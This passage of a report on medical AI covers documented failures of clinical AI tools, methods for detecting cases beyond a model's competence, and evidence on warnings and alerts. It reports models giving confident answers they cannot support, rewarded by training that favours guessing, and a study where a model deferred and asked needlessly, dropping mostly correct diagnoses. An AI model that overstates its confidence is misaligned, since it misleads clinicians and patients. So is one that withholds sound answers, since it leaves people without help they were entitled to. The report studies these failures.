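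No written limit would have prevented this error, because Google had proposed using the system to interpret scans and write reports. Like the sepsis alert, this was a permitted use that was beyond the system's competence. Google could have tested thousands of reports for missed findings without counting a wrong name as a mistake.

Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, found a less visible weakness in MedGemma, a later Google model. She gave it an X-ray of a patient's ribs. The model identified the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but described a normal chest when she asked only what the X-ray showed. A developer who validated the model only with detailed questions would have missed this failure.

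### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

ChatGPT Health is for patients, so there may be no clinician to catch a bad answer before someone acts on it. Soon after the product launched in January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether it recommends emergency care to people who need it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

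*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* appeared in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient cases covering 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians independently assigned each case one of four urgency levels, from non-urgent to emergency, based on guidelines from medical societies. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and barriers to care, and collected 960 responses.

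ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle urgency levels and badly at both extremes. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product's advice was too urgent in 65 percent of responses to non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52 percent of responses to emergencies. The study's abstract gives 35 percent and 48 percent for the same two levels, which appear to be the shares of correct responses.

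The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed were mostly the less obvious ones. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. If the pregnant patient with type 1 diabetes developed ketoacidosis, a two-day delay could kill her or the fetus.

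The 52 percent comes from a stress test, so it does not estimate how often real users get dangerous advice. The emergency responses came from only some of the 60 cases, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the result. The test also produced one response for each version of a case, whereas a real user can add symptoms and answer questions. A longer conversation might reveal the danger or give the user more chances to play it down.

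The figure also applies to an early version, and OpenAI has since reported that its models recognise urgent cases better. Rerunning the same 60 cases would show how much has changed.

OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment is little help to someone deciding whether to go to hospital tonight, because deciding how soon a patient needs care is neither diagnosis nor treatment in the ordinary sense. A cautious user might conclude that the disclaimer also covers questions about how urgently they need care, but the product answers them. A statement that the product cannot rule out an emergency would set a clearer limit.

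### Known errors and known harm

None of these four cases includes a documented injury to a patient. They differ in how close the error came to actual care.

| Case | Where the evidence comes from | Use in patient care at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Recorded interviews, and users' reports from outside medicine | Yes, in a modified version |
| Pieces | A state investigation of accuracy claims | Yes, in at least four hospitals |
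| Med-Gemini | An example in a research paper | No |
| ChatGPT Health | Written cases | Yes, by patients |

For Whisper and Pieces, the lack of known injuries is weak evidence of safety. Tom's Hardware noted in its Nabla coverage that no complaint had been recorded against a medical provider over invented text in AI notes. But visits are confidential, and an invented sentence in a patient's record looks like any other charting mistake. To prove harm, someone would need the recording, the note and evidence that a later decision depended on the false sentence.

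Shah told The Verge that Providence, while analysing an AI tool, found that a person had mistakenly recorded a positive cancer result as negative. The tool then read that note and repeated the mistake. Each repetition would make the error look better confirmed to the next doctor who opened the record. Shah did not say what happened to the patient.

### Where a runtime warning could have helped

Each case is the clearest example of a different kind of failure, though some fit more than one. For example, Whisper's stated limit was also vague, and OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT Health also conflicted with its disclaimer.

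| Kind of failure | Clearest case | Most useful warning during use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody passed the limit on to users | Whisper | Mark text that the software produced from near-silent audio |
| The limit was too vague to apply | ChatGPT Health | Urge immediate care when the answer mentions danger signs |
| The marketing contradicted the need for caution | Pieces | Mark sentences that have no support in the patient's record |
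| The task was within the stated use but beyond competence | Med-Gemini | Mark anatomical terms that do not exist |

A warning would probably have been most useful with Whisper, because software can measure silence without understanding medicine. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by transcribing the same audio twice and comparing the results. A note-drafting product could do the same during a visit, using roughly twice the computation, but it would miss any invented sentence that appeared in both runs. Aparin and colleagues could also detect invented text from patterns inside the model, though they tested this on audio without speech rather than on pauses in a conversation.

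Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the danger signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. A second program could compare the explanation with the advice and intervene when they conflict, but this would not help when the explanation also missed the danger.

ChatGPT Health already had one kind of runtime warning, an alert for users at risk of suicide. Gizmodo reports that the researchers found these alerts inconsistent as well. An unreliable alert can be worse than none if users take its absence to mean they are safe.

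With Pieces, a warning would have come too late to affect the hospitals' decision to buy, which they based on the advertised rate, but it could still have helped the staff who read the summaries. Providence has added what Shah calls "confabulation alerts" wherever it uses AI, but The Verge gives no figures on how many errors they catch.

Checking the output against a dictionary of anatomy would easily catch Med-Gemini's error, but the model itself would have difficulty detecting it. If Google is right that the model learned "basilar" from its training data, a warning based on the model's own confidence would probably not have been triggered, because the model would have processed the wrong word as normal.

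## Whether a model can recognise a case beyond its competence

A product can warn a clinician during use only if software detects that something is wrong with the case. It could look for three different problems:

- The case is outside the stated use. For example, a clinician asks about a child in a product intended for adults.
- Information is missing. The clinician asks for an insulin dose but doesn't mention that the patient is pregnant.
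- The answer is probably wrong, even though the product covers the case and the clinician has described it fully.

A check for one of these problems can easily miss the others, just as a device could pass the FDA's proposed tests for staying within scope but fail those for expressing uncertainty.

### A device that checks its own input

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and reports a result without a clinician interpreting the images. A separate algorithm first checks whether the four photographs show the right area and have good enough focus, colour balance and exposure. If they do not, the device indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator can try again. It may also recommend drops to widen the pupils. If the photographs are still too poor, the device returns "insufficient image quality"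 instead of a diagnosis.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the device in 10 primary care offices. Of the 852 people whose eyes experts had also graded, 33 (4 percent) got no result. Ten of those 33 (30 percent) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24 percent of the people who got a result, so a clinic should not treat a missing result as a sign that a patient's eyes are healthy.

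The quality check does not detect wrong results. Among people whose photographs passed the check, the device missed 25 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy. A clear photograph can also show signs of diseases that the device does not test for, such as glaucoma and macular degeneration. The device gave a negative result to 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of 26 people with possible signs of macular degeneration.

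The developers could build this check because they knew in advance what a usable photograph looks like. Defining a usable question is much harder, because a clearly written question can still leave out the one fact that matters.

### Measuring deferral

Computer scientists use the term selective prediction for systems that answer some cases and defer on the rest. Two numbers describe how well such a system works:

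Coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

Selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ cases answered

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10 percent. The developer adds a check that defers on 200 questions, including 60 of the 100 it got wrong. The model now answers 800 questions, a coverage of 80 percent, and gets 40 of them wrong, a selective risk of 5 percent.

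Deferring on 200 questions at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the error rate at 10 percent, so the check is useful. But it also withholds 140 correct answers, and a clinician has to deal with all 200 cases. A developer can usually lower selective risk further by making the model defer more often, but this reduces coverage.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a telemedicine study that counted an AI system's diagnosis only if the system reached a preset confidence threshold. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 percent of cases above the threshold and in 87.0 percent of the excluded cases. The threshold did pick out weaker diagnoses, but most of those it withheld agreed with the clinician's. The study also left out patients with a broad, uncertain list of possible diagnoses, for whom deferral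 would matter most.

### Methods for general models

#### Scope rules and classifiers

The simplest scope check is a rule in ordinary code, such as a form that rejects ages under 18. For free text, a developer can train a classifier:

1. The developer collects questions, and people label each one as in or out of scope.
2. A model learns from these labels to give each new question a score.
3. The developer chooses a threshold, and the product refuses or warns when the score passes it.

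If a product excludes pregnancy, a classifier can recognise a phrase such as "14 weeks pregnant". But a clinician may begin with a routine question about type 2 diabetes and mention the pregnancy ten messages later, so the classifier needs to check the whole conversation, not just the latest message. It also can't recognise a pregnancy that nobody mentions.

Scope checks enforce the intended-use statement, so they are only as good as that statement. If a company permits a task its model does badly, the classifier will let questions about that task through.

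#### Checks for missing facts

Missing information is easiest to detect when a fixed formula produces the result. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) recommends using a language model to extract facts from the clinical note and ordinary code to decide whether those facts are enough to determine a risk score.

For example, the HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items, including the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If the troponin result is missing and the other items add up to 4, the total must be between 4 and 6, so the patient is at moderate risk whatever the result. If they add up to 3, the total could be from 3 to 5, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the software has to ask for the result. If nobody can supply it, *Unknown is not normal* recommends using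 the higher-risk category.

The important design choice is to record a missing result as unknown, because software that assumes a normal value could put a patient who is having a heart attack in the low-risk group. As with UpDoc, the language model still has to extract the facts correctly, and most clinical questions have no formula that determines which facts are necessary.

#### Stated confidence

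A user can also ask a model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* with six models and 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. They first asked each model to answer and explain, then showed it the answer and asked for a score from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

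They measured the results with expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives 90 percent confidence for 100 answers and gets 80 right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

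| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The averages hide differences between specialties. The mean error across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) similarly found that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the specialty and the type of question. A threshold that a hospital sets with dermatology questions may let through far more errors in another department.

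A calibration error of 0.10 does not imply at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way. A model with 70 percent stated confidence and 80 percent accuracy also has an error of 0.10, because it is underconfident.

A model can be well calibrated and still not show which cases should be deferred. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right and gives 90 percent confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A developer can use confidence to choose cases for deferral only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

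Early models were bad at recognising when a case was beyond their competence. Madrid, Diehl and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty*, gave GPT-4 with plug-ins 541 questions from the German medical exam of spring 2023. Its average confidence was 92.3 percent when it was right and 88.6 percent when it was wrong. With averages this close, any confidence threshold for withholding answers would probably let many errors through or block many correct answers.

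#### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Language models generate words partly at random, so an uncertain model will often give different answers. In tests on medical questions, agreement has generally predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence.

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed, takes account of this:

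1. The software collects several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Another model groups the answers that have the same meaning.
3. The software calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, from the share p of answers in each group: entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p.

Suppose the question is whether to change a patient's insulin dose. If all ten answers recommend an increase, the entropy is 0. If nine recommend an increase and one recommends no change, it is 0.47. If five recommend an increase, three no change and two a decrease, it is 1.49, and the product should probably defer.

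Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, although the software can produce them at the same time. This method also misses any error that the model repeats. If the model has learned a wrong dosing rule, it may apply the rule in all ten answers, and the entropy will then be 0.

#### Unfamiliar cases

Out-of-distribution detection looks for cases unlike those the developer used to train or test the system. The software converts each earlier case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. It does the same for the new case and measures its distance from the nearest earlier ones. If the distance is unusually large, the software warns the clinician.

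Hospitals don't have a general model's training data, but they can measure how far a new case is from their own test cases. The main problem is that similar text can describe cases that need very different treatment. Adding the word "pregnant" to a long case description barely changes its embedding but may completely change the right dose. A routine question in unusual wording may also look unfamiliar even though the model can answer it well.

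A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Maximin Lange, who tested language models with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a patient from an unfamiliar context the same confidence score as a textbook case. In *Predictive metacognition*, a study outside medicine, every model had a higher calibration error on a new set of questions, even though the models answered more of them correctly. So a hospital can't assume that a model well calibrated on one kind of question will be well calibrated on another.

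#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it on multiple-choice medical questions. One version of the method has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses an acceptable miss rate, α. For α = 0.1, the set should contain the right answer at least 90 percent of the time.
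2. The model answers calibration questions with known answers. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. The researcher finds the threshold that 90 percent of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new question, the software keeps every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 15 percent. For a question about insulin, the model gives 60 percent to increasing the dose, 25 percent to no change, 10 percent to a decrease and 5 percent to stopping. The set contains the first two options. If a product answered only when the set contained a single option, it would defer here.

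Conformal prediction guarantees that P(right answer in set) ≥ 1 − α. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population and their order doesn't matter. If a hospital calibrates the method on adults with type 2 diabetes, the guarantee doesn't cover a pregnant patient with type 1. The hospital therefore can't rely on conformal prediction to detect an out-of-scope case, because the guarantee assumes that there are none. The hospital would also have to recalibrate whenever the provider changes the model.

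Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all patients. If 2 percent of patients are pregnant and the set omits the right answer for every one of them, it can still include the right answer for 90 percent of patients overall.

The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the product answers. The method may miss the right answer in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the product answers only the 500 cases where the method gives a single option, and all 100 misses are among them, 20 percent of its answers will be wrong.

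Machcha and colleagues found that larger answer sets generally went with lower accuracy, so set size is a useful signal that a model may be wrong. Adding an option to abstain made the sets larger, though some of the increase may come from having one more option. Removing key facts from the question had a much smaller effect on the models' uncertainty, which is a bad sign for clinical use. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, which a free-text treatment plan does not have, and a probability for each answer, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models.

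### How well current models recognise their limits

#### Questions without a right answer

A model can only defer well if it recognises that it cannot answer. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) examined metacognition, meaning a model's ability to assess its own knowledge. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, almost all the models in that study failed to recognise when missing information made a question unanswerable, and answered with full confidence.

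*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test, called MetaMedQA, with two newer models and 1,373 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 58% | 82% |

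The strong conclusion Griot and colleagues reached in 2025 is out of date, because GPT-5.5 has much of the ability they found lacking. Comparing it with GPT-4.1-nano exaggerates the speed of progress, though, because GPT-4.1-nano is a very small model. GPT-5.5 still missed nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers pose the questions. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from two sets of exam questions, and five frontier models still chose a wrong option 53 to 82 percent of the time. Prompts that emphasised safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

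*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reported much lower rates, 6 to 18 percent, on similar questions. In that test, the models could choose "None of the other answers is correct", and the instructions said that such an option might be right. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), the models had an "I abstain" option instead, but they rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

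One possible explanation is that "none of the other answers" is a familiar exam answer, while "I abstain" means giving up on the question. If so, models may be better at spotting a faulty exam question than at deciding not to answer. Clinicians rarely give a model a list of options, so these percentages do not estimate how often it should have deferred in practice.

#### Missing information in conversations

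Afrasyab also ran a more realistic test by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good response would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. The table shows the share of responses that answered confidently as if nothing were missing.

| Model | Judged by GPT-5.5 alone | Judged by the three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
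| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 scores much better when it judges its own answers. In a sample of 50 responses, the AI judges rated 66 to 84 percent as appropriate, while the stricter of two independent doctors rated 52 percent as appropriate. The true rates of overconfident answers may therefore be higher than those in the table.

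The deletions were crude. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 stopped mid-word, which makes the gap easier to notice, and 14 could still be answered. The test used only 50 conversations, so the small differences between models mean little. The same four models scored 92 to 96 percent on ordinary exam questions, so medical knowledge was probably not the main problem.

Patients often leave out information without any sign that it is missing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was complete, frontier models recognised in 5.2 percent of cases that they could not yet decide. When only 20 percent of the information was left, the figure rose to just 13.8 percent. A model that is not told how suddenly a headache began may mistake a brain haemorrhage for a migraine.

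Some models ask questions when a case is incomplete. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 cases about patient safety events, each missing a fact. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models it classed as frontier averaged about one question per case. Models specially trained for medicine almost never asked, so a medical label does not guarantee that a model will ask when information is missing. The small model Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely asked for the missing fact.

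A simple instruction can also help. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to identify missing information, ask focused questions and check the request for mistaken premises. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with this prompt. But the score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't measure how many gaps the models found.

#### Asking and deferring can make results worse

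When models are more cautious, the answers they still give are not always better. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) created 200 cases by revealing 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients. GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 each had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In more than two-thirds of the cases, at least two of the models chose different actions.

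With all the information available, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, while GPT did so in 2 percent. Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Their results work out as follows:

| Qwen's choices | Diagnoses given | Wrong diagnoses | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 137 | 32 | 69% | 23% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 108 | 30 | 54% | 28% |

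When Qwen had more ways to be cautious, it gave fewer diagnoses, and most of the ones it dropped were correct. A slightly larger share of the diagnoses it still gave were wrong.

Qwen's questions did not help much either. It gave a diagnosis in 68 percent of cases after receiving a fact it had chosen and in 57 percent after receiving a random fact, but the diagnoses were about equally accurate (65 and 67 percent, respectively). The extra information may have made the model more likely to answer without improving its accuracy.

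This was a small test with synthetic patients, and nobody had established when deferral was correct. GPT also ran with its reasoning turned off, so the test probably understates what it can do. The Qwen result still shows why a developer should report coverage and selective risk together. If a developer advertised only the number of deferrals, its product could look safer while the answers got worse.

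#### Long conversations

A model's confidence can also change during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the patient. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to stick to answers they had already given, but overcorrected when challenged. In another study, leading models revised their judgments less well than experienced physicians as new information arrived. The models were overconfident and rarely concluded that a new fact changed nothing.

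If a clinician writes "are you sure?", a drop in the model's confidence may reflect the challenge rather than the evidence. A product could reduce this problem by putting a summary of the patient's facts into a new conversation and comparing the two answers. This would not help if the summary repeated a wrong weight or an invented test result from the first conversation.

There is much less evidence on how often clinical conversations gradually move beyond a product's stated use. Most of the medical tests above use a single question or a short exchange, so a hospital should not assume that their results apply late in a long conversation.

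### Which problems software can detect now

The newest of these tests covers GPT 5.6, but OpenAI's healthcare agents already run on GPT-6 models. Newer models may well recognise missing information better. The table is a judgment based on the methods and results so far.

| Problem | Example | Detectable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or out-of-range input | A blurred photograph, or an age below 18 | Yes, with fixed checks |
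| Missing value in a known formula | No troponin result for a HEART score | Yes, if the software extracts the other facts correctly |
| Exclusion that the user mentions | "14 weeks pregnant" in a product that excludes pregnancy | Usually, if the developer built a check |
| Answer that changes between attempts | Increase the dose in one answer, reduce it in another | Often, at extra cost |
| Missing fact in an open question | Nobody mentions the pregnancy | Sometimes |
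| Unfamiliar patient in familiar words | A rare condition that resembles a common one | Poorly |
| Wrong answer that the model gives every time | A wrong dosing rule from the training data | Not from the model's own confidence |

Developers succeed most when they can specify the problem in advance. A hospital could add several of these checks with current models. For an insulin product, it could require the clinician to enter the type of diabetes and whether the patient is pregnant. Missing information, which is otherwise hard to detect, could then be found by checking the form.

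### Why confident errors are the hardest

Stated confidence, agreement and conformal prediction all use signals from the model itself. When the model has learned something false, those signals can look the same as when it has learned something true. Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia" was probably an error of this kind.

Training may make the problem worse. According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual ways of training and testing language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test with four options per question and no penalty for mistakes, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost a third of a point, a random guess would average zero too. Model providers could add such a penalty, but it would discourage only the guesses that a model can recognise as guesses.

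Users can also introduce false information. Sivanathan and colleagues report that when researchers put an invented test result, physical sign or disease into a prompt, models built their reasoning on it in 50 to 82 percent of cases. The answer may follow logically from what the user wrote, so it may not vary between attempts.

Raising the threshold doesn't lower the error rate if the model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers. Suppose this is true of the 800 answers in the earlier example, 40 of which were wrong. If the model defers on another 400 cases, this will remove about 20 errors and 380 correct answers. The error rate will still be about 5 percent, and clinicians will have to handle 600 of the 1,000 questions themselves.

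To find such errors, someone has to compare the answer with evidence from outside the model. Code can recalculate a dose, and a clinician can check the guideline the model cites. A second language model is a weaker check because it may have learned the same mistake. For insulin in pregnancy, a hospital could also test the model on past cases that its diabetes specialists have reviewed. If the model does badly, the hospital can block questions on that topic in advance, even if the model assigns high confidence to its answers.

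## Whether the model should warn the clinician, and in what form

Software can catch some of the cases that a general model is likely to get wrong, but this protects patients only if clinicians respond. Supporters of runtime warnings could set out their argument like this:

1. At the moment of decision, clinicians do not read a product's written limits.
2. The software receives the details of the case at that moment.
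3. Clinicians act on warnings.
4. Warnings during use therefore reduce harm to patients.

Clinicians almost certainly don't read written limits during a visit, although few studies have measured this directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a median consultation time of 11 minutes in a trial in Kenyan clinics. OpenAI spreads its written limits over several documents, and a clinician could easily spend 11 minutes just finding them.

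The software receives the case only as the clinician describes it. A tool built into the patient record has more information than a public chatbot, but neither can warn about a pregnancy that nobody has recorded.

The claim that clinicians act on warnings is the weakest part of the argument. The conclusion also depends on warnings being right often enough and on clinicians still checking answers that have no warning.

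### Disclaimers in the answers

The simplest warning is a sentence in the answer stating that the model is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how common such disclaimers are. The study used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, each put three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

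The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety, so a clinician asking about a drug would rarely have seen one. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Those average about 10 percent, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to many of its answers.

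They did not count advice to see a doctor, which is much more common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers recommended seeing a medical professional. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent count in *Curbside Chatbots*, collecting 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They wrote each case in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient.

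| Count | Disclaimer that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | Advice to consult a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues, four models | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, patient or caregiver asks | 14% | 95% |
| Flathers and colleagues, clinician asks | 6% | 66% |

The higher figures in the newest count don't prove that disclaimers have come back, because Flathers and colleagues used different questions, models and counting methods from Sharma and colleagues. Disclaimer use also varied by model, with Qwen 3.5 Plus adding one to 91 percent of its answers and 21 of the 41 models adding one to less than 2 percent. The figures for advice to consult a professional may be somewhat too high, since the AI judge found such advice in 85 percent of a test sample and human coders found it in 74 percent.

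Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. This would probably achieve little for clinicians, who already know that the model is not a doctor and can't use a sentence that appears every time to pick out the answers that need checking. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

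Reis and colleagues found that all four models referred patients to a doctor more explicitly when the problem was more urgent. But the urgency of a case doesn't show whether the model can handle it. A model may handle a typical heart attack well and a mild but rare rash badly. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to people seeking information, uses a better rule. It gives credit for a prominent, specific disclaimer when the answer substitutes for professional judgment, and for omitting the disclaimer when none is needed.

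### How clinicians respond to alerts

Hospitals have used drug-interaction alerts, a kind of runtime warning, for decades. The electronic record warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that may interact, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these alerts. The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

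Doctors also override most severe alerts. At one teaching hospital, they overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" drug interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. About half of the alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. Some were false alarms because the software did not account for facts about the patient, such as heart tracing results.

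Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 alerts in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant ones, and clinicians still accepted only 40 percent. Reviewers then examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and considered 68.2 percent appropriate. The remaining third exposed patients to dangers such as very low blood pressure. A broader review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. Override rates therefore measure how often warnings fail to change decisions, not how often clinicians make mistakes.

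There is also little evidence that these alerts improve patients' health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated odds of these interactions were 14 percent lower with alerts, with a confidence interval from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher, so a useful benefit remains possible.

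#### A language model that checks the clinician

Alerts from a general model can be much more relevant than those from a table of drug pairs. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It runs in the background of the patient record and checks the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may ignore. A red pop-up blocks further work until the clinician acknowledges it.

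*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers included employees of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

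Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at the same network, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients within 14 days, compared with 2.0 percent in the control group. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

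An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. They paid far more attention to it than doctors pay to drug interaction alerts, although the two sets of studies measured attention differently. The panel still considered 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified.

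AI Consult's alerts concern mistakes by the clinician and do not warn that GPT-4o itself may lack the competence to help. The Kenyan results therefore support the idea that clinicians will respond to a good alert, but they don't test a warning about the model's own competence.

### What happens when a wrong answer has no warning

Clinicians might not need a warning if they reliably noticed bad answers themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

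Physicians who could see only unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who could see flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably harmed the performance of those who looked at them more than the averages suggest. Training evidently did not protect these physicians, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped.

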